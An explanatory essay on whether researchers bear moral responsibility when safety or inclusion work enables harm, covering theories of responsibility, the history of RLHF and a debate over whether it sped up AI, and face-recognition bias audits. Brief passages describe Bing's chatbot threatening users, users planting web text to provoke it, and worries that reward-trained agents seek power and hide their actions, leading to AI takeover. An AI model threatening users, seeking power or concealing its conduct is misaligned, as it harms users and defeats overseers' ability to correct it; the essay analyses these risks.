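# The moral responsibility of researchers whose safety or inclusion work enabled harm

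## What does it mean to hold researchers responsible for what others do with their work?

Philosophers and scientists have argued for decades over how far researchers are responsible for what other people do with their results. The usual examples are the physicists behind the atomic bomb and, more recently, biologists who alter dangerous viruses. But the question also applies to researchers whose aims were protective. Safety work is research meant to prevent a technology from causing harm, and inclusion work is research meant to make a technology work for, or reach, people it had failed or left out. Both sometimes help somebody else do harm.

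The researcher in these cases wanted to protect people, and someone else freely chose the harmful use. Yet without the research, the harm would have been more difficult to do or would have reached fewer people. Good intentions seem to matter here, but they don't seem to be enough. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces a 2005 statement on biosecurity by the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies. In the statement, which academies from more than 60 countries endorsed, the panel told scientists that "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of their work. A researcher could accept this and still wonder about the harder case, in which she considered misuse, went ahead for good reasons, and people got hurt anyway.

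### Four senses of responsibility

Part of the trouble is the word "responsible", which people use to make at least four different claims.

Researchers can be called responsible in a purely causal sense, meaning that their work made some difference to what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but whether she is to blame for it is a separate question.

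Blameworthiness concerns what a person deserves. Resentment, criticism and sometimes punishment are fitting responses to a blameworthy person, but they are unfair to someone whose actions only helped cause the harm.

People also say "responsible" when they mean that someone owes repair, whether in money, help, an apology or work on a remedy. Someone can owe repair without being to blame. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car. Few people would blame the driver, but many would still expect the driver to help pay for the damage. In *Varieties of responsibility*, a study of people who bring new technologies into the world, Van de Poel and Sand (2018) distinguish liability from blameworthiness, and both from accountability, obligation and virtue.

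The remaining sense of responsibility concerns the future. Parents are responsible for their children before anything has gone wrong, and a researcher may similarly have a duty to prevent harm that nobody has yet done. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, calls this prospective responsibility, as distinct from retrospective responsibility for past events. Whether someone is to blame for a harm often depends on whether they had a prospective duty to prevent it. The philosopher John Forge illustrates this with the example of a swimming pool in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). An ordinary swimmer has no obligation to watch other people's toddlers, but a lifeguard does, and is open to blame for what follows if they look away.

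Researchers' responsibility depends largely on whether they are more like the swimmer or the lifeguard. Forge thinks all scientists have something like a lifeguard's role, because science changes people's lives so deeply and not always for the better. Ehni adds that nobody else can predict or regulate the misuse of new results without scientists' help. This reason would give even a researcher who had done nothing wrong a duty to help, simply because she understands the tool better than the police or the legislature.

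When a scientist says "I'm not responsible for that" and a critic answers "yes, you are", they may both be right. The scientist is rejecting blame, and the critic may only want her to help fix the problem.

### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers think it is fair to blame a person only if she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates both conditions with a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase. If a running child shoved the visitor into the vase, the visitor lacked control. If the owner had just put the vase behind a door that the visitor opened, the visitor did not know it was there and could not have been expected to. In both cases the visitor helped cause the breakage but is not to blame.

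Researchers usually control whether they start a project, how they design it and what they publish, but not what their readers do next. The control condition for blame has to apply to these choices rather than to the final harm. If it applied to the harm, nobody could be blamed for what a free adult did with something they supplied, not even a gun dealer who had just heard the customer's plan. Researchers also differ in how much control they have over their own choices. Someone who alone holds a dangerous result can withhold it, while a junior member of a large team may be able to do little more than object or leave. After publication, hardly anyone can take the result out of circulation.

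The knowledge condition is more complicated. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, distinguishes four things a person might have to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and her alternatives. In its running example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing in the relevant sense, but he may still be at fault for his mistake if he ignored a warning sign above the button.

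Philosophers disagree about how specific John's foresight must have been. On one view, he is to blame for Mary's broken arm only if he believed that she would or might break it. On another, it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Hardly any researchers foresee the exact misuse of a result, down to the agency that will buy it and the people it will harm, so the first view would excuse almost all of them. Many would admit, if pressed, that some misuse was possible, so the second view, taken alone, would excuse almost no one.

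A common middle position is that researchers are responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen. The philosopher Heather Douglas takes this view in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, holding scientists responsible for unintended uses that were plausible and easy to foresee. In her terms, a scientist who never thinks about such uses is negligent, and one who foresees them and does nothing is reckless. She still places the primary blame on the person who commits the harm, because intentions matter, but the scientist may bear some too.

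### Excuses and justifications

A person who has caused harm can be held responsible for it in several ways, and the differences matter when researchers defend themselves. Duff imagines someone who comes home to a badly damaged car and learns who drove into it. The owner can fairly demand an explanation but should not blame the driver yet. Duff calls this first stage answerability. Blame comes second, and only if the explanation fails.

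The driver might say that swerving into the car was the only way to avoid a small boy. This is a justification, a reason why the act was not wrong. Or the driver might say that the steering failed despite careful maintenance. This is an excuse, by which the driver admits there was no good reason to hit the car but denies being at fault. In both cases the driver accepts having something to answer for, unlike a driver who says "it was Jones, not I."

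A driver who causes a crash may truthfully say that they had a reason for what they did, or that they had no control, and still be to blame. Swerving to save a snail is not a good enough reason. A driver whose steering failed after years without a service had no control at the moment of the crash, but could have prevented it earlier.

Researchers give all of these answers. "The work did more good than harm" is a justification. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives this kind of justification for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. It treats deliberate misuse of alignment methods as a real risk but opposes halting the research, arguing that badly aligned chatbots have already figured in reported suicides and that criminals can do more with models that lack safeguards. "Nobody could have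 seen this coming" is an excuse. "I wrote a paper, and somebody else built the weapon" is close to the answer about Jones, but it is incomplete, because writing the paper was also an act and the researcher can still answer for it.

The choice of defence matters in practice because a researcher who claims a justification says she would be right to do the same again in the same circumstances, while one who offers an excuse concedes that she should have acted differently had she known.

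### Dual use and the routes from protection to harm

Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from trade control, where it described goods with both civilian and military uses. Ehni points out that it now conflates several distinctions, between intended and unintended uses, beneficial and harmful ones, and legal and criminal ones. He focuses on uses that are unintended, harmful and criminal, such as a terrorist attack. But many harmful uses are legal where they happen, most obviously government surveillance, and researchers cannot count on the law to stop those.

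Almost any knowledge is dual use in this broad sense, so the label alone gives little guidance on what anyone should do. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, reserves the term "dual-use problem" for cases where someone is deciding whether to create or spread scientific knowledge that has both good and bad uses, and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible.

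Research with a protective purpose can still be dangerous. The United States Government (2026), in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, defines dangerous research partly by what it seeks and partly by what it achieves or might well achieve. In AI, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the possibility that techniques for controlling a system's behaviour in fine detail reduce the danger of AI takeover while also helping malicious people who get hold of the controls. It treats whether they do so on balance as an empirical question, and recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of the risk.

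Protective work can lead to harm by at least four routes.

A tool built to prevent harm can also be used to cause it. Knowing how to recognise a danger is often most of what it takes to produce one, and a program that ranks things from safest to most dangerous can also rank them in the opposite order. For example, drug developers use software that predicts toxicity to rule out poisonous candidates, but the same software will propose poisons if someone reverses the sign of its score.

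Safety work can make a risky product usable. Erratic behaviour puts customers off, so a researcher who fixes it may also remove what was keeping the product off the market. Safety researchers helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. RLHF helped turn erratic text generators into chatbots that companies could sell.

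Inclusion work can extend a system to people it used to miss. This helps them when the system provides benefits, but it takes away some protection when the system is used to identify suspects. For example, face-recognition software that has improved on darker-skinned faces will unlock phones for more people with darker skin, and it will also help the police identify more of them in a crowd.

Finally, the work can give a system an undeserved reputation for safety or fairness. Customers and regulators who hear that experts have worked on a product's safety may stop asking questions about it. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for AI models that reason step by step, lists a "false sense of security" among the possible harms of its own method. This disclosure, made on a conference checklist, is much weaker than evidence that anyone has become less careful.

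These routes to harm differ in how much wrongdoing they require from other people. Someone has to plan to reverse a toxicity model to find a poison. But a product that has become usable or gained a good reputation can do harm through ordinary sales, without anyone deciding to hurt people. In that case the researcher cannot point to one wrongdoer, though she may be able to point to many other contributors.

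### Between weapons research and pure science

A scientist who designs a weapon intends it to exist and work. Forge argues that the scientist always needs a justification, because the objective of the job is to supply tools for harming people. Safety and inclusion researchers have no such objective, so if intention were all that mattered, they would not be responsible for the harm others do with their work. Some philosophers have held roughly that view, including J. L. Mackie, whose "straight rule" made people responsible only for what they do intentionally.

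Forge rejects the rule, and one of his examples comes close to safety work. In it, a physicist studies the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel. She wants to make better fuel rods and get rid of hazardous waste, but she knows that the same process yields material for bombs. Forge holds her responsible for the weapons use she foresaw, even though she never wanted it. He also concedes that supplying the means to harm is different from harming, and that it takes further argument to extend the strict prohibition on harming to supplying the means.

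Ehni compares a scientist whose published findings help a terrorist to someone who leaves a pile of stones lying about, or explains how to make them, rather than someone who hands over a stone and promises a reward for throwing it at a window. In most places, leaving the stones or explaining how to make them is harmless. But if people nearby are looking for stones to throw, and the scientist should have known it, Ehni thinks it may be negligent, and he assigns the scientist a low degree of responsibility.

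Basic scientists are at the other end, and may have no use in view at all. Nobody expects Newton to have foreseen every application of gravitation. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that when radium was discovered no one knew it would prove useful in hospitals, and that scientists must do such work for its own sake. Others have gone further and said that scientists need not concern themselves with uses. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin assigned them to "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". Thomas Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism and thinks there is a presumption against it. He argues that people expect the makers of household cleaning chemicals to consider whether a buyer might be making illegal drugs, and that scientific knowledge is also a tool.

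Isolationism offers little defense to researchers whose work was meant to protect people, even if it can excuse basic scientists, because they chose their projects for the effects they expected. A researcher who won a grant by describing the patients her work would save has already predicted how it would be used, so she can hardly claim afterwards that predicting its uses was not her responsibility.

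Her forecast may still have been narrow. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many life scientists may not fully recognise when their work has harmful potential. Concentrating on one danger can make another harder to see. A toxicologist may spend a career studying how drugs could accidentally poison patients without ever considering that someone might want to use one as a poison.

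## Did alignment research speed up the AI development it was meant to make safe?

RLHF is probably the clearest case of safety work making a risky product usable. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, has publicly debated critics about whether it did more harm than good. Both sides' numerical estimates of the harm are guesses, but they make it easier to see what the disagreement is about.

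### How RLHF works

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it may not do what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked the company's GPT-3 model, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and describes how the researchers used RLHF to train a version, InstructGPT, that wrote the story.

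OpenAI researchers first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses no ratings.

Next came the comparisons. The model wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Every ranking gives a set of pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

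$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model scores one answer two points above another. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first answer is 88%. If the rater does, the loss for that pair is about 0.13. If the rater picks the other answer, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players'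 ratings predicts who will win.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that it earns higher scores. Nobody has to read these answers, which is why the method is affordable. In its basic form, the algorithm tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

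where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it would have done so before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If the model has become ten times as likely to give some answer, that answer loses $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, from its score. The number $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is.

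The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. A language model trained to maximize its score without limit will find answers that score well but that a person would not like. The penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling raters to reward humility.

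### Whose preferences the model learns

Neither formula includes a term for truth, kindness or the user's interests. The reward model learns which answers raters prefer, so if they preferred answers that praised a ruling party, the same code would produce a model that praised that party.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors were mainly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions the researchers had written. OpenAI's customers also had some influence, because the prompts came largely from them. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

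The researchers also decided that, during training, raters should put helping the user ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted. In most cases the finished models followed users' instructions, even if that could hurt someone. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both models were asked to be respectful, but that its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when both were asked for toxicity. The training had made the model better at following both kinds of instructions.

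The researchers suggested that different groups could have models trained on their own preferences, to avoid imposing one group's values on everyone. A religious community might welcome this, but a state propaganda ministry might too. Collecting the human ratings for this training is also getting cheaper. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a version of RLHF that needs far less human data.

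### From a safety proposal to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and Arbital's *Efficient feedback* sets out an early version. Many proposals for keeping AI under control relied on people giving a system frequent feedback, which was too expensive even for experiments. *Efficient feedback* suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and provide most of the feedback in their place. It also considered having raters compare answers instead of giving absolute scores, since they could keep making comparisons as the system improved, whereas someone would have to keep readjusting the scores.

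In 2017 Christiano joined OpenAI full time and began to build it. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The resulting paper opens with the problem that nobody knows how to write a formula that defines a clean table or a scrambled egg for a robot. A robot that optimises a crude substitute may do something nobody wanted.

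In the experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which the system behaved better. Simulated robots trained on 700 of these choices did nearly as well as robots trained on the true scoring formula. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a formula. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and on some games the system fell well short of ordinary training even after 5,500 comparisons.

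The paper cites a long list of earlier projects on learning from human ratings, going back to 2009. It describes its own contribution as making the approach work with modern deep learning and on much harder tasks.

An early attempt with language models, also in 2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

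That effort led to a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The RLHF stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

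Researchers had a safety reason for wanting reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be cheap and effective. If aligned models cost more or performed worse, a penalty they called an "alignment tax", companies would have an incentive to use unaligned ones. So they counted RLHF's low tax as good news. But a method with a low enough tax improves the product, and companies will use it whether or not they care about safety. Safety researchers who want their methods adopted can't easily avoid improving the product too.

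OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time.

### The estimates of 2023

Early in 2023 Christiano published a justification of his work on RLHF, saying he still stood behind the decision to do it. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems, such as how people can rate work they can't check. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers could see where it failed and start fixing the problems. More ambitious proposals, in which AI systems debate each other or help people judge difficult work, use many of the same parts.

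He did not think the harm had been large. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time, because people would have underestimated AI for a while longer and investment would then have caught up more abruptly.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10. He also offered what he called wild guesses that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

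Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers publish, thought the harm was much greater. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited most of its success to RLHF.

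When Christiano objected that the figure was implausible, Habryka explained his estimate. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought this total could swing by about 50% from year to year, and that roughly half of the swing, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well particular products did. ChatGPT would have to be responsible for 8% to 20% of that amount to account for $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

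Christiano had been thinking of a narrower total. Once he saw the definition, he said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion, because this was only 2–5% of the year's total. Another participant thought Habryka's totals were inflated, since spending on that scale would require each big technology company to hire tens of thousands of people. But by then Christiano and Habryka were mostly disagreeing about what the money would do.

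| Who estimated | What the estimate covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including the race it started | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the new money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build human-level AI, where he guessed a dollar speeds up development three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically. He worried more about the number of competitors than about the lost weeks, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the laboratories that had been leading.

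The figures of "a few days" and "$10 billion" measure different things. Christiano's few days are one person's share of several years of work, while Habryka's estimate is for a product that many people built after Christiano had left. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures. To compare that with Christiano's estimate, one would have to divide it among everyone who worked on the method and reduce it to account for how soon someone else would have developed it.

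Christiano thought RLHF was bound to happen. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that the team would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have been talked out of developing RLHF, so his team was poor evidence of what the rest of the industry would have done. Even if RLHF was inevitable, whether that would excuse anyone is a separate question.

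Christiano thought safety researchers were more open to criticism for helping to train language models at all than for their work on RLHF in particular. He also conceded that the follow-up work he had hoped for, such as debate between AI systems, did not go well with models the size of GPT-3. It needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. This weakens his justification more than a few extra days of acceleration would, because the reason for doing RLHF early was to let the harder research begin early.

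### What the evidence can show

Much of the argument depended on how much RLHF improves a model already trained on good examples. If it improves the model only a little, ChatGPT would have done nearly as well without it, and Habryka's estimate is too high.

Christiano pointed to two models that OpenAI had sold to developers. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In the side-by-side comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, and because the public had not noticed how much the underlying models had improved since GPT-3.

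The newer model could have been better for reasons other than its training method, since OpenAI said that even models trained with the same method might have used different data. The older model, text-davinci-002, had also learned from human ratings, though without reinforcement learning. The comparison can therefore suggest how much reinforcement learning added, but not how much human feedback added overall. Average scores also don't measure how badly a chatbot will behave when strangers try to provoke it, which is what a company worries about before a launch.

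Habryka drew on a different case, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It sometimes called itself Sydney and became notorious for threatening and insulting users. An outside commentator had guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method to RLHF had not produced a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. He noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while other models trained without RLHF did not.

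The Bing case is weak evidence because nobody in the debate knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. The chatbot also searched the web, where users planted text to provoke it. At most, the case shows that a chatbot can go badly wrong if its developer skips RLHF and does the rest of the work poorly.

The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence because the researchers knew what they had changed. Raters liked GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then GPT-3 after supervised training, and liked it best after RLHF. InstructGPT beat OpenAI's supervised model in about 73% of comparisons. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, and it supports Habryka on the narrow question of whether RLHF made models noticeably more useful.

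But these results only measure raters' preferences. Showing that RLHF brought powerful AI closer would also require knowing how much of a product's popularity came from better answers, how much investment followed, and how far that investment advanced research. Nobody has measured any of this. Christiano was also judging his own work, and Habryka had spent two years arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. They agreed that RLHF sped up AI development, which is unsurprising given the method's commercial success.

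### Alignment as part of what makes AI work

Speeding up AI development is only one of the ways alignment research might do harm. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview published later in 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano whether he worried that Vladimir Putin or the Chinese government would read a paper on alignment and use it for their own ends. Christiano replied that alignment methods are "super universally applicable". He said that getting AI to do what someone wants is part of the technology, and that improving that part contributes to other harms from AI even as it reduces the risk of losing control.

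His main example was authoritarian rule. A dictator today depends on many people to carry out orders, and they have some power because they can refuse. Obedient AI systems could replace them. If alignment were bad enough, nobody could use AI this way, so poor alignment gives society some protection against misuse. Christiano accepted this but thought it was one of the least efficient ways to get that protection, and said it would be better to limit computing power or the most capable models first.

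He also guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good, though it was less bad than speeding up AI in general because it had prompted governments to start preparing. He still believed that alignment work had more than made up for the acceleration by reducing the risk of an AI takeover.

One of his arguments for this goes too far. He said that if faster progress were bad only because it left less time for alignment research, alignment research could never do more harm than good. But a project that brings powerful AI a year closer and does a week's worth of useful alignment research would do more harm than good. Whether the research helps overall depends on how much each project contributes, which is what he and Habryka had been arguing about.

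Censorship is the most obvious way for a government to use these methods, and there is some evidence of it from China. DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company released for download in January 2025, avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or repeats the government's position. It does this even on a user's own computer, where the company's website filters don't apply, so at least some of the censorship comes from training. That training may not have been preference training, since a developer could get the same behaviour by training a model to imitate censored answers.

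### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If alignment is partly a capability, it may be hard to tell whether a given piece of research has made AI safer or just more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. On a benchmark like that, a company can report progress on safety by training a more capable model, without doing any safety research.

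TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, was one of the benchmarks where scores correlated with general capability. Ouyang and colleagues had cited its results as evidence that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. They compared models of the same size, so the gains did not come from a bigger network, but the correlation makes it harder to tell whether they had improved truthfulness or general capability. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

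If safety scores correlate with capability across models, a researcher who defends her work by pointing to a better safety score needs to show that the score would not have risen anyway. The correlation does not show that working on a benchmark speeds up AI development, since more capable models might really be more truthful.

### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, this time to help oversee it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The foundation says he is a full member only of its own board and a non-voting observer on the company's. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has formal authority to halt the release of a model. Some safety researchers objected to his joining.

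In his *personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He was concerned partly because companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

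By November he was more worried. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as meaning a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. The following week he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

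Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that in the lectures Christiano and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a system for getting high scores and not for helping people. Christiano had similarly defended RLHF in 2023 as a first step that would eventually fail. He now expects the failure to matter sooner, and little of the follow-up work is ready.

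He now wants AI companies to pause improvements to their training algorithms. He argues that their security is too weak to prevent theft, so if they later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and get ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought fixing this would take months, and admitted that few people shared his view. He was talking about pre-training and reinforcement learning in general, so the pause would presumably cover much of the companies' ongoing work to make RLHF more efficient.

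## How did work to include people in technology make them easier to watch?

When inclusion work goes wrong, it often harms the people the researchers set out to help, whereas critics of RLHF mostly worry about harm to the public at large through faster AI development. The best-known example is face recognition, which for years worked worst on people with dark skin. Some researchers pressed companies to fix this, while other critics doubted that Black people would gain from software that could recognise them reliably.

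### Measuring whom the software failed

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had to wear a white mask for face-detection software to detect her in one of her projects. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, later tested products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers for classifying people in photographs as men or women.

As Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) explained in *Gender Shades*, the usual test sets could hide this kind of failure. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one set and 86% of another, so a product could score well overall while doing badly on dark-skinned faces. The researchers assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted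 the three darkest types as "darker". In the spring of 2017 the products misclassified these shares of each group:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The African portraits tended to have a lower resolution than the European ones, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the gap in accuracy. South Africa's portraits were about as sharp as Europe's, and every South African face that Microsoft's product got wrong belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

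The companies received the results in December 2017, and Buolamwini and Gebru named them publicly the following February. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions of their software. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from about 21 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34 to 17 at IBM. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, lower than the 17% Raji and Buolamwini measured, because it counted only guesses in which its software had more than 99% confidence.

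Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. Nobody had tested those two products in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and the comparison can't prove that publicity made the difference. Raji, Gebru and colleagues gave more persuasive evidence in *Saving Face* (2020), which tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Auditors had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for errors in guessing gender, and on that task the gap between their best and worst groups was now half a percentage point or less. On guessing age, which those audits had not covered, it was about 29 points. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited before, had a gap of 19 points on gender. Microsoft and Amazon seem to have fixed the task they had been criticised for.

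Guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, which is what police usually want to do. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on tasks that included judging whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. So the gender audits show that public criticism can push companies to serve a neglected group better, but they are not evidence that those companies became better at identifying Black suspects.

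### Hassein's objection

Hassein (2017), a Black programmer and organiser in Brooklyn, argued against this kind of inclusion before the first audit came out. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, he wrote that he understood the wish to rid software of bias and felt for Buolamwini when he heard her describe the mask. But he asked who would gain from systems that could reliably identify Black people.

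Hassein expected the people running face recognition on any large scale to be mainly "our oppressors", by which he meant above all the police. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of American adults were already in a law enforcement face database, often because of their driver's licence photos. Baltimore police had used face recognition to identify people in the unrest that followed Freddie Gray's death in 2015. Hassein thought the police would go on using such tools against Black people. If so, software that fails on Black faces gives Black people some temporary protection, which fixing the software would remove. He suggested demanding a ban on police use instead, and developing ways to fool the software.

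Hassein is a police and prison abolitionist, and a reader who thinks the police do some good will care less that Black people become easier to watch. But much of the argument doesn't depend on abolitionism. It requires only that police use the technology more on Black people than on others, in ways that leave them worse off.

Inaccurate face recognition hides people only some of the time, which weakens the argument that including them made them easier to watch. It can miss someone who is in a database, but it can also match them to somebody else, which can get an innocent person arrested. The 2019 government test found that many algorithms falsely matched Black people more often than white people, exposing them to more suspicion.

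His proposals also conflict slightly. He wanted to ban police from using the technology because it was so unreliable, but a campaign on those grounds depends on somebody measuring the errors and may stop working once a company corrects them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, avoids this problem by opposing police face recognition whether or not it is accurate, as Guariglia (2025) explains in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

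### The auditors' own doubts

By 2020 the auditors themselves were raising doubts. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji all worked on *Saving Face*, which uses the celebrity test to illustrate five ethical concerns about auditing face recognition.

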